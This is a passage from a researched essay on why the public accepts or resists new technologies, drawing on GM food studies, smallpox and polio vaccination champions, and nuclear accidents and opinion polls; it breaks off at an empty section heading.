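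About 35% of bidders refused to buy a product once they knew it was GM. Another 42% were still willing to buy but lowered their bids, by 26.5% on average, and 23% didn't mind or bid more. These responses were much less hostile than French opinion as Ruffieux reports it, with 89% opposed to GM ingredients in their food and 79% in favour of a ban. He also reports that those who refused had mostly placed low bids on the product even before they knew what it contained. That fits the benefit hypothesis quite well, since people who hardly wanted the product gave up little by refusing it. A general explanation of what GM crops are and why farmers grow them made no significant difference.

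A New Zealand team set up roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand and five European countries and labelled the fruit as organic, conventional or "spray-free" GM, although none of it was GM. Over 2,700 customers visited, and the team varied the prices. Scitizen's *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* (2007), the team's own summary, reports that organic fruit did best in every country when prices were equal. When organic fruit was 15% above the market price and GM fruit 15% below it, GM fruit had the largest estimated share in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany, and at least 30% in Britain and France.

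The stalls show that price matters, but not how much the promise of spray-free fruit mattered, because every GM label carried that promise. The summary's only evidence on that point comes from hypothetical questions in a Eurobarometer survey. In it, 51% of respondents said they would definitely or probably buy GM food if it contained fewer pesticide residues, and 36% said they would if it were cheaper.

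*How to change consumer perception of crop biotechnology and GMO foods* (Zhang and Wilson, 2018) reports that 35% to 50% of participants, depending on the product, would not buy GM food at any price, even after learning how it could help them personally. The lower figure is very close to the French result. A visible benefit seems to persuade people who are reluctant or indifferent, but to have little effect on the roughly one third who are firmly opposed.

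In *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, Bearth and Siegrist (2016) combined 26 studies of food technologies. They could not determine whether perceived benefit generally matters more than perceived risk, because the correlations of both with acceptance varied greatly from one study to another.

### Useful products that met resistance

Golden Rice is the best-known GM crop with a health benefit for the people who eat it. Scientists engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill children, especially in poor countries where people eat little besides rice. Yet in April 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit to grow Golden Rice commercially.

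A similar dispute has begun over another Philippine crop, a GM rice enriched with iron and zinc. After the rice won approval for propagation, MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and NGOs, warned of serious health and environmental risks and of harm to farmers' livelihoods, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

Golden Rice shows that a large benefit does not guarantee acceptance. It is weaker evidence that people reject products that would help them, because campaigners and judges stopped it before most of the families it was meant for could buy it. Its benefit is also hard to see, since people can't taste vitamin A and parents can't tell whether the rice saved their child from going blind. Vitamin A is also available from capsules and vegetables, at least in principle. Even supporters of the crop don't expect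 people to buy it for its nutrition alone. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), from an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, describes a Philippine study in which acceptance was also associated with communication and with how easily people thought they could buy the rice.

Many shoppers also distrust food irradiation, a useful process that kills germs with radiation, partly because of its name. People think less of products labelled "treated with irradiation" than of products labelled "treated with ionization". As with vitamin A, the benefit is preventing a harm, in this case food poisoning.

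### Americans who ate GM food anyway

The United States poses the opposite problem for the hypothesis, because Americans have eaten GM food for three decades, mostly without any benefit they could notice. By 2018, about 70% of processed foods there contained GM ingredients, according to Hingston and Noseworthy.

One reply is that Americans did see a benefit in GM food, at least in the abstract. In the 1999 survey, 69% of Americans agreed that it was useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. *Public perceptions of agri-food applications of genetic modification* (2013), a review of 70 articles, also found that people in North America and Asia saw more benefits and fewer risks than Europeans did. But the United States had no national labelling rule for most of this period, so many Americans bought GM food without weighing its benefits and risks.

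The record of individual products fits the personal-benefit explanation even less well. The first GM food on sale, in 1994, was the Flavr Savr tomato, which its makers had altered to stay firm longer so that it could ripen on the vine and taste better. It offered shoppers an obvious benefit and demand was high, but it cost so much to produce and distribute that it never made a profit. The University of California's *Fruits of biotechnology struggle to emerge* (2004) notes that ten years later, no GM tomatoes were on sale in the United States and other GM fruit and vegetables had almost disappeared. Meanwhile, GM soybeans, maize, canola and cotton had captured large shares of their markets.

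So the American products that offered shoppers a benefit mostly failed, while those that offered them no visible benefit did very well. The best explanation is that the benefit has to reach whoever makes the choice. Farmers made that choice for American field crops, and they gained a good deal. Shoppers had no such gain, but they also had no label to react to.

### What kind of benefit counts

The evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. People who know about a technology and can refuse it are more likely to accept it if it visibly benefits them or someone close to them and they have no easy substitute.

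The explanation with the best support is the visibility of the benefit. When engineered food was cheaper, more shoppers in British supermarkets and at roadside stalls bought it than opinion polls would have predicted. Almost all of this evidence concerns price, so it is less certain whether a visible health benefit would work as well.

The evidence that the benefit must be personal is weaker, because the main survey asked about benefits to "many people", and people without diabetes approved of engineered insulin. A comparison of nuclear power and X-rays suggests that personal benefit may still matter. In 2013, Americans rated nuclear power as more beneficial to society than X-rays, but X-rays have never met a comparable backlash, perhaps because patients can see that the scan benefits them.

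The evidence that acceptance depends on a lack of substitutes comes mostly from remarks in discussion groups and from French consumers who readily gave up products they had not much wanted. Insulin counts against this idea, because patients switched to the engineered version while a working alternative was still available. Mobile phones fit it better. Gaskell and colleagues point out that people kept buying them through years of alarm about brain damage, and nothing else did the same job.

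Even in its narrower form, the hypothesis explains differences between products better than differences between countries. Nuclear power provides the same electricity in any country, yet Germany abandoned it while China is still building plants. European and American shoppers were offered much the same GM foods, but Europeans saw less use in them, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why.

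## Champions and trust: who vouches for a technology

Europeans and Americans may have reached different views of the same GM foods because they relied on different people's judgment. Hardly anyone can check whether a vaccine is pure or an altered gene is harmless, so most people go by what someone else says or does. A champion is a visible person or organization that vouches for a technology, often by using it first.

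Champions could win acceptance for a technology by demonstrating it or by endorsing it. A mother who lets a surgeon inoculate her own child in front of witnesses gives them some evidence, whether or not they like her. A president who praises nuclear power provides no evidence about reactors, but people who trust him may extend that trust to a technology they can't assess. A successful demonstration should therefore persuade some sceptics too, while an endorsement should mostly persuade the champion's admirers, and its effect should fade if the champion's reputation does.

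### Smallpox inoculation in London

Smallpox inoculation looked reckless, since it meant putting fluid from a smallpox sore into a scratch on a healthy person. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English writer, learned of it in Turkey, where her husband was ambassador. Smallpox had killed her brother and scarred her face. In March 1718 she had her young son inoculated there. A local woman inoculated one arm with a needle, and the embassy's surgeon, Charles Maitland, did the other with a lancet.

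Littleton (2021), in *Lady Mary Wortley Montagu*, describes how Maitland inoculated Lady Mary's daughter in April 1721, after Lady Mary had returned to London, while prominent physicians watched. A severe smallpox epidemic was under way. Caroline, Princess of Wales, was interested but wanted more evidence before she risked her own children. In August, six Newgate prisoners agreed to be inoculated, and all survived and went free. Early in 1722 Caroline arranged a second trial on eleven children, who also survived. According to Weiss and Esparza (2015), in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, her physician, Hans Sloane, still would not firmly recommend the operation, so the decision was hers. She had two of her daughters inoculated on 17 April 1722.

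*Medical Advance and Female Fame* (Grundy, 1994) shows that much of the fierce opposition to inoculation concerned who was vouching for it. William Wagstaffe, a physician at a leading London hospital, sneered that the practice came from "a few Ignorant Women" in an illiterate country. A clergyman, Edmund Massey, preached that the first inoculator was the devil, who had covered Job in boils. Newspapers split along party lines, with those that backed the government also backing inoculation. Then the Earl of Sunderland's two-year-old son died days after the princesses were inoculated, and a servant of Lord Bathurst's died a month later. Both had recently been inoculated. Grundy doubts that inoculation killed either of them, but the press spent weeks blaming it for the boy's death.

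Krylova and Earn (2020), in *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries*, report only 857 inoculations in all of Great Britain from 1721 to 1727, when London alone had at least half a million people. Yet Lady Mary wrote in 1723 that "the whole Town" was following her example, and Littleton calls the inoculation campaign a great success. Grundy found that a high proportion of the parents who had their children inoculated early on personally knew Lady Mary, Princess Caroline or an enthusiastic doctor, and many had lost relatives to smallpox.

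Inoculation grew more common in the 1740s and spread quickly after 1762, when Robert Sutton replaced deep cuts with light ones, which made it safer and cheaper. One London hospital inoculated 29 people in 1750 and 1,084 in 1768. Both of the famous champions were dead by then. They probably made inoculation respectable among people they knew, but its lower price and greater safety probably explain most of its wider spread.

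Historians also disagree about whether inoculation needed Lady Mary to reach England. Genevieve Miller argued in 1980 that the Royal Society, which already had reports from Turkey, would have introduced it without her. Grundy replies that the two routes can't be separated, since Lady Mary's own doctors were Fellows of the Society. France, a rough comparison, had the same reports but no royal champion until 1774, when Louis XV died of smallpox and Marie Antoinette persuaded the new king to be inoculated. Weiss and Esparza say the practice was much less established there than in England. That fits the idea that champions helped, though the two countries differed in many other ways.

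### Boston and the first death counts

Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister, championed smallpox inoculation in Boston in 1721. He had learned of it from Onesimus, an African man he enslaved, who had been inoculated as a child. Mather persuaded only one of the town's medical practitioners, Zabdiel Boylston, who first inoculated his own son and two people he enslaved.

Mather's prominence brought inoculation his enemies as well as his followers. Mass Moments' *June 26, 1721* describes a newspaper campaign, threats that kept Boylston on his farm, and a town ordinance against inoculation. Someone threw a grenade into Mather's house with a note that read, "I will Enoculate you with this, with a Pox to you." The writer was a former member of Mather's congregation, and according to American Heritage's *1721 Two Hundred Seventy-five Years Ago*, Mather had recently made enemies in a dispute over a new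 church. The news that Boylston's first three patients had recovered was what won people over, and they began to seek him out in defiance of the ban.

Meanwhile, a Yorkshire physician named Thomas Nettleton proposed settling the argument by counting deaths. James Jurin, the Royal Society's secretary, advertised for cases and published yearly totals, and Boylston travelled to London to publish his own. James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* gives both men's figures:

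| | Boston: deaths | Boston: death rate | England: deaths | England: death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught smallpox naturally | 844 of 5,759 | 14.7% | 2,848 of 22,151 | 12.9% |
| Inoculated | 6 of 282 | 2.1% | 13 of 624 | 2.1% |

This comparison overstates the benefit of inoculation, because everyone who was inoculated took the risk, while someone who refused might never catch smallpox. But the epidemic killed nearly 8% of Boston's population, so even a person who didn't yet have the disease was safer being inoculated by Boylston. Opponents objected that inoculators turned away pregnant women and the sick, so their patients were healthier than the people smallpox struck at random. They also had reason to fear that inoculated people would infect others.

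The figures still changed minds. When smallpox returned to Boston in 1730, several doctors offered inoculation, including William Douglass, who had led the attack on Boylston nine years earlier. The results had persuaded Douglass, who had not come to trust Mather.

### The polio vaccine

In the 1950s, polio frightened American parents every summer. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity best known for its March of Dimes campaign, paid for the search for a vaccine. President Franklin Roosevelt, a polio survivor, founded it with his law partner in 1938. By 1954 it had put $7.5 million into the field trial and $9 million into buying vaccine, according to *'Salk Hops'* (Mawdsley, 2016). Schoolchildren raised nearly a fifth of the foundation's yearly income, so many families had contributed to the vaccine long before anyone offered it to them.

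The 1954 polio vaccine trial drew wide public attention. The magazine Distillations reports that 1.6 million children in 44 states took part. American Heritage's *Miracle Workers* cites a Gallup poll which found that more Americans knew about the trial than knew the president's full name.

Jonas Salk, who had developed the polio vaccine, wanted to vaccinate volunteers and compare them with their unvaccinated schoolmates rather than use a placebo. This plan was flawed because educated and affluent families were the most likely to volunteer, and their children were also the most likely to get polio (Crawford, 2019). The trial used both designs. In most areas, doctors vaccinated second-graders and observed the grades above and below. In the others, they randomly gave about 200,000 children the vaccine and about as many a placebo, and neither the doctors nor the families knew which a child had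 received.

In the randomised areas, the polio rate was 28 per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 71 among those given a placebo. Among children whose parents refused to take part, it was 46. Comparing vaccinated children with this last group would therefore have made the vaccine look much less effective than it was. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who had once taught Salk but had no part in developing the vaccine, ran the evaluation and announced the results on 12 April 1955. The government licensed the vaccine the same day.

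Salk had already immunised his own family, and news articles almost always mentioned it, according to Last Word on Nothing's *Polio and a Father's Certainty* (2014). It is hard to say how much this mattered. Bruce Fye, a medical historian who took part in the trial as a boy, told Distillations that parents enrolled their children because they were terrified of polio.

Teenagers are a better test of champions because most did not think polio threatened them. In October 1956 Elvis Presley, then 21, was vaccinated against polio in front of press photographers before appearing on *The Ed Sullivan Show*. Gavi's *A little less hesitation, a little more action* reports that about 10% of New York City's teenagers had been vaccinated by then. In 1957, only 19% of American teenagers had received all three recommended injections and 30% had received none, even though most younger children had received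 at least one by 1956. Mawdsley blames the low uptake on fear of needles, a price of $3 to $5 per injection, and the name "infantile paralysis", which made polio sound like a disease of small children.

Smithsonian Magazine's *How Elvis Helped America Eliminate Polio* quotes Mawdsley as saying that Presley had a real effect, but "not an overwhelming one". Mawdsley gives more credit to teenage volunteers, who held dances that required proof of vaccination and urged girls not to date unvaccinated boys. He still considers their campaign a mixed success.

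### Eisenhower and Monsanto

President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed an international agency to put nuclear material to civilian use, and the United States later supplied other countries with research reactors and training. In September 1954 he waved a ceremonial wand in Denver to start a bulldozer more than 1,000 miles away in Pennsylvania, at the site of the first full-scale American nuclear power plant.

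Atoms for Peace had some success at first. Governments built reactors, and the public in Germany and elsewhere welcomed them through the 1960s. But the programme relied on public trust in Eisenhower and his government, which was also testing hydrogen bombs. In March 1954, fallout from one test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress broke it up in 1974. When Americans grew less willing to take their government's word, the programme had no independent body to vouch for it.

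Monsanto, the American company behind many of the first GM crops, was a less trusted champion. In the summer of 1998 it spent about £1 million on newspaper advertisements in Britain. These were more open than most corporate publicity, and some told readers how to contact the company's critics. That autumn, a leaked report by Monsanto's pollster described "an ongoing collapse of public support". The following year, Britain's advertising watchdog upheld several complaints about the campaign, and Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, conceded that many people had taken the company's confidence for arrogance.

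*What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to just over half in Britain. The advertisements can't account for much of this, since opposition also rose steeply in countries where they didn't run, and the scare over Pusztai's potatoes began that August. The advertisements may have increased opposition slightly by drawing attention to GM food. Gaskell found that opinion became more negative where press coverage was heaviest, even when the coverage was not especially hostile.

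Monsanto also faced a champion on the other side, the Prince of Wales, who wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 1998 that he would not eat GM food or serve it to his guests. He sold his own line of organic products, but this seems to have done little harm to his credibility.

### What the successful champions had in common

Independence from the seller, personal exposure to the risk and a result that people could see are the obvious candidates.

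| Champion | Stood to gain from sales? | Took the risk? | What could people see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lady Mary and Princess Caroline | No | Yes, with their children | Children who survived |
| Mather and Boylston | Boylston did | Yes, with Boylston's son | Recoveries, then death counts |
| Salk and the National Foundation | Not directly | Yes, with Salk's family | A published trial |
| Elvis Presley | No | Slightly; the vaccine was already in wide use | An injection |
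| Eisenhower | Indirectly, through American industry | No | Ordinary electricity |
| Monsanto | Yes | No | Nothing a shopper would notice |

Financial independence helps a technology's champions win trust, but it isn't essential. In London, each side of the inoculation dispute accused the other of greed. Wagstaffe thought inoculators were exploiting their patients for money, while Lady Mary doubted that English doctors had "Virtue enough to destroy such a considerable branch of their Revenue". Boylston practised inoculation for a living and still won over his rivals.

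Champions who expose themselves or their families to a risk build trust only if the public can see the result. In May 1990, during the scare over mad cow disease, the British agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. This couldn't show that beef was safe, because the disease takes years to appear. In 1996, the year GM food reached British shops, the government acknowledged that infected beef had probably caused fatal brain disease in people, and the burger became a standard example of why ministers shouldn't be believed.

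A visible result has the most support, but it depends on people also seeing what happens to those who go without. Bostonians could compare Boylston's patients with their dying neighbours. Nuclear power offers no such comparison, because nobody can identify the people coal smoke would have killed. This makes it hard to separate the champion's effect from the benefit's. All three successes were vaccines or inoculations against terrifying diseases, and the two clearest failures were not medical.

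### Does trust come before approval?

Psychologists have studied the second route, lending trust, mostly through surveys. The best-known model comes from the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist, who surveyed 1,001 Swiss adults for *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In his model, trusting the institutions that use gene technology leads people to see more benefit and less risk in it, and these two perceptions determine whether they accept it. Trust has no direct effect on acceptance. The model fitted his data very well.

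However, Siegrist measured everything at once, so a good fit doesn't show that trust causes acceptance rather than the reverse. People who already like GM food may trust its makers and regulators for that reason. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005) tested this alternative on three sets of British data in *Trust in Risk Regulation: Cause or Consequence of the Acceptability of GM Food?* They concluded that trust was more an expression of people's attitude to GM food than a cause of it. If they are right, the affect heuristic also affects how people judge the regulator.

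An experiment can show better than a survey whether trust in a source shapes attitudes to a technology or the reverse. For *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), Lynn Frewer, Joachim Scholderer and Lone Bredahl gave 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain information about GM beer or yoghurt, attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. If trust came first, the same text should have been more persuasive when attributed to a more trusted source, but the source made very little difference. Instead, participants' existing attitudes to GM food predicted how far they trusted the supposed source.

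There is some evidence that the link between trust and acceptance varies by technology. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) cites a series of studies linking trust to acceptance of GM food and nanotechnology. But in its own 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict support for developing it.

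### How much difference a messenger makes

The yoghurt leaflet was a weak test because participants had nothing to decide. Researchers could test messengers on a real decision when people were choosing whether to get a Covid-19 vaccine.

Sophia Pink, James Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, tested endorsements of the COVID-19 vaccine on 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse it reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than a neutral group's and 7.0% higher than those of people who saw Democrats endorse it. The messenger's identity mattered here, although many people who intend to get a vaccine never do.

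In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Bradley Larsen, Timothy Ryan and colleagues (2023) spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Donald Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine on Fox News, and measured the effect on vaccinations. They estimated that the video led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county that received it, or about 104,000 in total, at a cost of under a dollar each. But the evidence is statistically weak, and the true effect could be close to zero.

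The most convincing result comes from the Czech Republic. Vojtěch Bartoš, Michal Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, found that 90% of doctors trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. Telling people the true figure, without using a famous champion, raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study.

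A 4-point effect is valuable to a health ministry, but it is small beside the 19-point rise in French opposition to GM food over three years. The Czechs who heard the doctors' view also already had a free vaccine and, in the epidemic, a reason to take it. Each experiment tested only one brief message, so they can't rule out a larger effect from years of contact with a trusted body, such as the National Foundation's contact with the families who collected dimes for it.

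## Accidents: when a mishap ends a technology and when it does not

The death toll alone doesn't determine how much an accident damages a technology. The polio vaccine had trusted backers and a published trial, but in late April 1955, two weeks after the US government licensed it, doctors began to report paralysis in newly vaccinated children. Ten people died, yet vaccination resumed within weeks. In March 1979, part of a nuclear reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed no one, but many people still blame it for the end of nuclear construction in the United States.

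### From event to cost

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous consequences. They borrowed an idea from communications theory, in which every transmitter that passes on a signal strengthens some parts of it and weakens others. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. Something happens, such as an accident, a leak or a worrying report.
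2. Scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and friends pass on information about it, and each of them selects and reinterprets what they heard. Heavy coverage, public disagreement among experts, dramatic predictions and frightening associations (mushroom clouds, in the case of nuclear energy) all tend to increase alarm.
3. People work out what the event means, partly by talking to others who share their values.
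4. They respond by avoiding a product or a place, by protesting, or by demanding new rules.
5. These responses impose costs, which can spread to companies and industries that had nothing to do with the event. Other people then react to the costs, and the cycle can repeat.

The third step matters most for comparing technologies. A train wreck can kill many people yet cause little political disturbance, because people think they understand railways. A small accident at a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. Kasperson and colleagues call this the event's signal value.

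A mishap can hurt a producer's competitors, even in other countries. In one example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then people around the world cut their consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, by more than a quarter.

The same process can also lead people to underestimate a risk. Kasperson and colleagues thought Americans paid too little attention to smoking, indoor radon and driving without seat belts. They also did not regard amplification as a mistake by the public, because a technical estimate that counts only deaths and injuries leaves out other real losses, such as the loss of confidence in the institutions that are supposed to prevent accidents.

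The framework's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome, since a strong public reaction counts as amplification of the risk and a weak one as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling" framework and left open whether it would predict anything. But parts of it can be tested. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk they described grew with retelling. The sociologist Allan Mazur, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), found that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of news coverage.

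### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radiation. According to government estimates, the two million people living nearby received a smaller average dose than a chest X-ray gives.

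The official statements did much more harm than the radiation. A spokesman for Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, said there was no danger of a meltdown, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, then said one was possible. Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Reports followed that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, but this fear was based on a miscalculation.

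*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near meltdown and a cover-up, opened twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. The nuclear industry had dismissed its plot as far-fetched, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. No one can say how many minds the film changed, but it gave journalists a ready comparison and made the industry's earlier assurances look foolish.

In a 1994 review of three decades of polls, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that before the accident about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately after the accident, the two sides were about even, at roughly 45% each.

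Much of that change was temporary. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which reviews more than forty polls, follows a question the pollster Harris asked repeatedly. Supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. By August the lead was back to 19 points. It disappeared for a while in the autumn, when a presidential commission's report put the accident back in the news, but by January 1980 it was 12 points. This fits Mazur's finding about the volume of coverage.

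Other results fit the idea of amplification less well. In the week after the accident, 67% of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, slightly more than the 64% who had said so the previous October. Opposition to a local plant hardly changed either, because most of the shift had happened before the accident. By October 1978, 56% opposed a plant in their own community and 35% favoured one, a sharp reversal of earlier polls.

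Three Mile Island weakened the belief that nuclear accidents were flukes. Between 50% and 75% of respondents, depending on the wording, rejected the suggestion that it was a freak occurrence, and consistent majorities accused Metropolitan Edison of hiding the danger. Even so, only 15% to 20% wanted to shut every nuclear plant for good.

People in other countries drew different conclusions from the same news. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. Although 76% of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic, they seem to have decided that it had little bearing on their own programme. Even so, only 13% thought France was immune.

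### Did the accident stop American nuclear power?

American utilities stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although the accident is usually blamed for ending construction by frightening the public and prompting expensive new regulations. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) dates the last order to 1978, after several years with very few orders. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and 40% of all the reactors they cancelled between 1960 and 2010 were cancelled before the accident.

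The main reason was that Americans stopped needing so many new power stations. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, fast enough to double every ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to about 3%, while the plants that utilities had ordered during the boom were still under construction. Utilities normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above 30% until at least 1984. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that spent billions of dollars before earning anything.

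Koomey also describes problems the industry caused itself. Companies scaled up reactors before they had learned from the smaller ones, and some began construction with as little as 10% of the design finished. In 1978, a new law opened electricity generation to independent companies. Investors in these companies had to bear cost overruns themselves, whereas utilities had been able to pass them on to customers.

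Construction costs are the best evidence against the claim that the Three Mile Island accident changed little. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus that compared reactors finished before the accident with those under construction at the time. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, so high interest rates don't directly explain the difference. Pielke attributes it mainly to safety requirements that regulators imposed on half-built plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* concludes that costs soared for about a third of the American fleet and that the country stopped building reactors as a result.

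The comparison exaggerates the accident's effect because it groups reactors by when they were finished. A reactor begun in 1970 falls into the first group if it was finished in 1976, but into the second if problems delayed it until 1981. Slow and expensive projects collect in the later group whether or not the accident harmed them. Some utilities also deliberately slowed construction because they did not need the electricity.

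Costs had also been rising steeply before the accident. According to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, they rose by 190% among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before Three Mile Island. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) also object to leaving out interest, since it is a real cost of building slowly, and accuse the 2016 study of using data selectively.

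France built reactors through the same years, and AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that its costs rose much less than American costs did. American plants under construction in 1979 took as long as 13 to 17 years to build. The American response to the Three Mile Island accident could well explain some of the gap between the two countries, but France also had a single state utility building standard designs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that response.

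The American nuclear fleet kept growing for eleven years after the accident, as utilities finished plants they had already started. According to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, it peaked at 111 reactors in 1990, and 44 of the 94 now running began operating in the 1980s. Some economists still give the accident most of the blame for the end of that growth. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted it, which is wrong if taken literally.

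Orders had dried up before the accident, so it cannot explain why they did. It probably explains some of the extra cost and delay at plants then under construction, and some of the later cancellations. It may also have discouraged utilities from ordering again once demand caught up, but this effect is the hardest to test because cheap gas plants were available by then. Koomey and Hultman think the other causes together mattered more than the accident, but they doubt anyone will ever be able to measure each cause's share exactly. That seems right, which makes this accident a poor example of one ending a technology, even though it is the most famous.

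### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the recovery

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents.

*Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa 2001) reports that most Americans supported new nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, were ambivalent after it, and were firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. But opposition had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, before Chernobyl, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which draws on Rosa's data. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a pollster that works for the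 nuclear industry, similarly reports that support for new plants took three years to drop after Three Mile Island. Those were years of cancelled reactors and huge bills, so Americans may have turned against nuclear power partly because it was failing commercially.

Sweden offers better evidence that Chernobyl itself changed minds, because rain deposited fallout on some districts and not others, more or less by chance. In *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, Mehic (2023) found that voters in more contaminated areas were more likely to vote for the Green Party, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. Opposition to nuclear energy grew most among people who followed the local media closely, as one would expect if news coverage amplified the accident's effect.

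Chernobyl's effect on reactor construction is less clear. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed immediately and permanently after the accident, mostly in democracies. They argue that fossil fuel interests exploited the public's fear, and estimate that the resulting air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, a number they warn against taking literally. But reactors take many years to build, so the number that opened in the late 1980s depended heavily on decisions from the 1970s. Those earlier decisions must have caused part of the slowdown, and new orders in the United States had already stopped before the accident.

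French support for nuclear power dropped from its usual level of about 60% to 46% after Chernobyl, but it was rising again within six months. Mohorčich (2017), in *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption*, thinks France's lack of alternatives explains much of this resilience. In 1973, imported oil supplied 75% of France's energy, and its price quadrupled within months. France had little coal or oil of its own, while the United States had plenty of both.

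In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Radiation killed at most a handful of people, while the evacuation contributed to the deaths of more than 2,000, many of them elderly. Germany decided that year to phase out nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. Americans reacted more mildly. In a Harris poll reported in PR News' *Following Japan's Crises, American Public Is Divided on Nuclear*, 41% favored new plants and 39% opposed them, compared with 49% and 32% three years before.

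American support has since recovered on almost every measure:

| Question | Earlier | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 49% in 2019 | 61% in 2025 |
| Favour building more plants (Pew) | 43% in 2020 | 59% in 2025 |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 32% in 2019 | 46% in 2026 |
| Favour a plant in their own area (Gallup) | 34% in 2001 | 45% in 2026 |
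| Support nuclear power (ecoAmerica) | 49% in 2018 | 58% in 2026 |

Nuclear energy does worst in polls that ask about building a plant nearby, which 53% still oppose (Gallup, 2026). Results also depend on who runs the poll and how. Bisconti reported 77% in favour of nuclear energy in 2026, far more than the independent pollsters found.

Fading memories of accidents can't fully explain the recovery in support for nuclear power. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support reached 62% in 2010 and that the only majority against came in 2016, when petrol was cheap. Gallup suggests that inflation since 2021 helped to bring people back. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, a benefit few people were looking for in 1979. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power*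 (2026) found that 73% still worry about safety, 7 points fewer than in 2018. Worry about cost rose to 70% over the same period.

The recovery has produced few power stations. In the decade to 2025, three American reactors opened and eight closed. Two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of half-built reactors in 2017 because of delays and cost overruns, while a similar pair in Georgia survived only with federal help. The other reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and closed in 2019, when gas was cheap. Technology companies now want to restart it to power AI data centres.

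### Accidents that technologies survived

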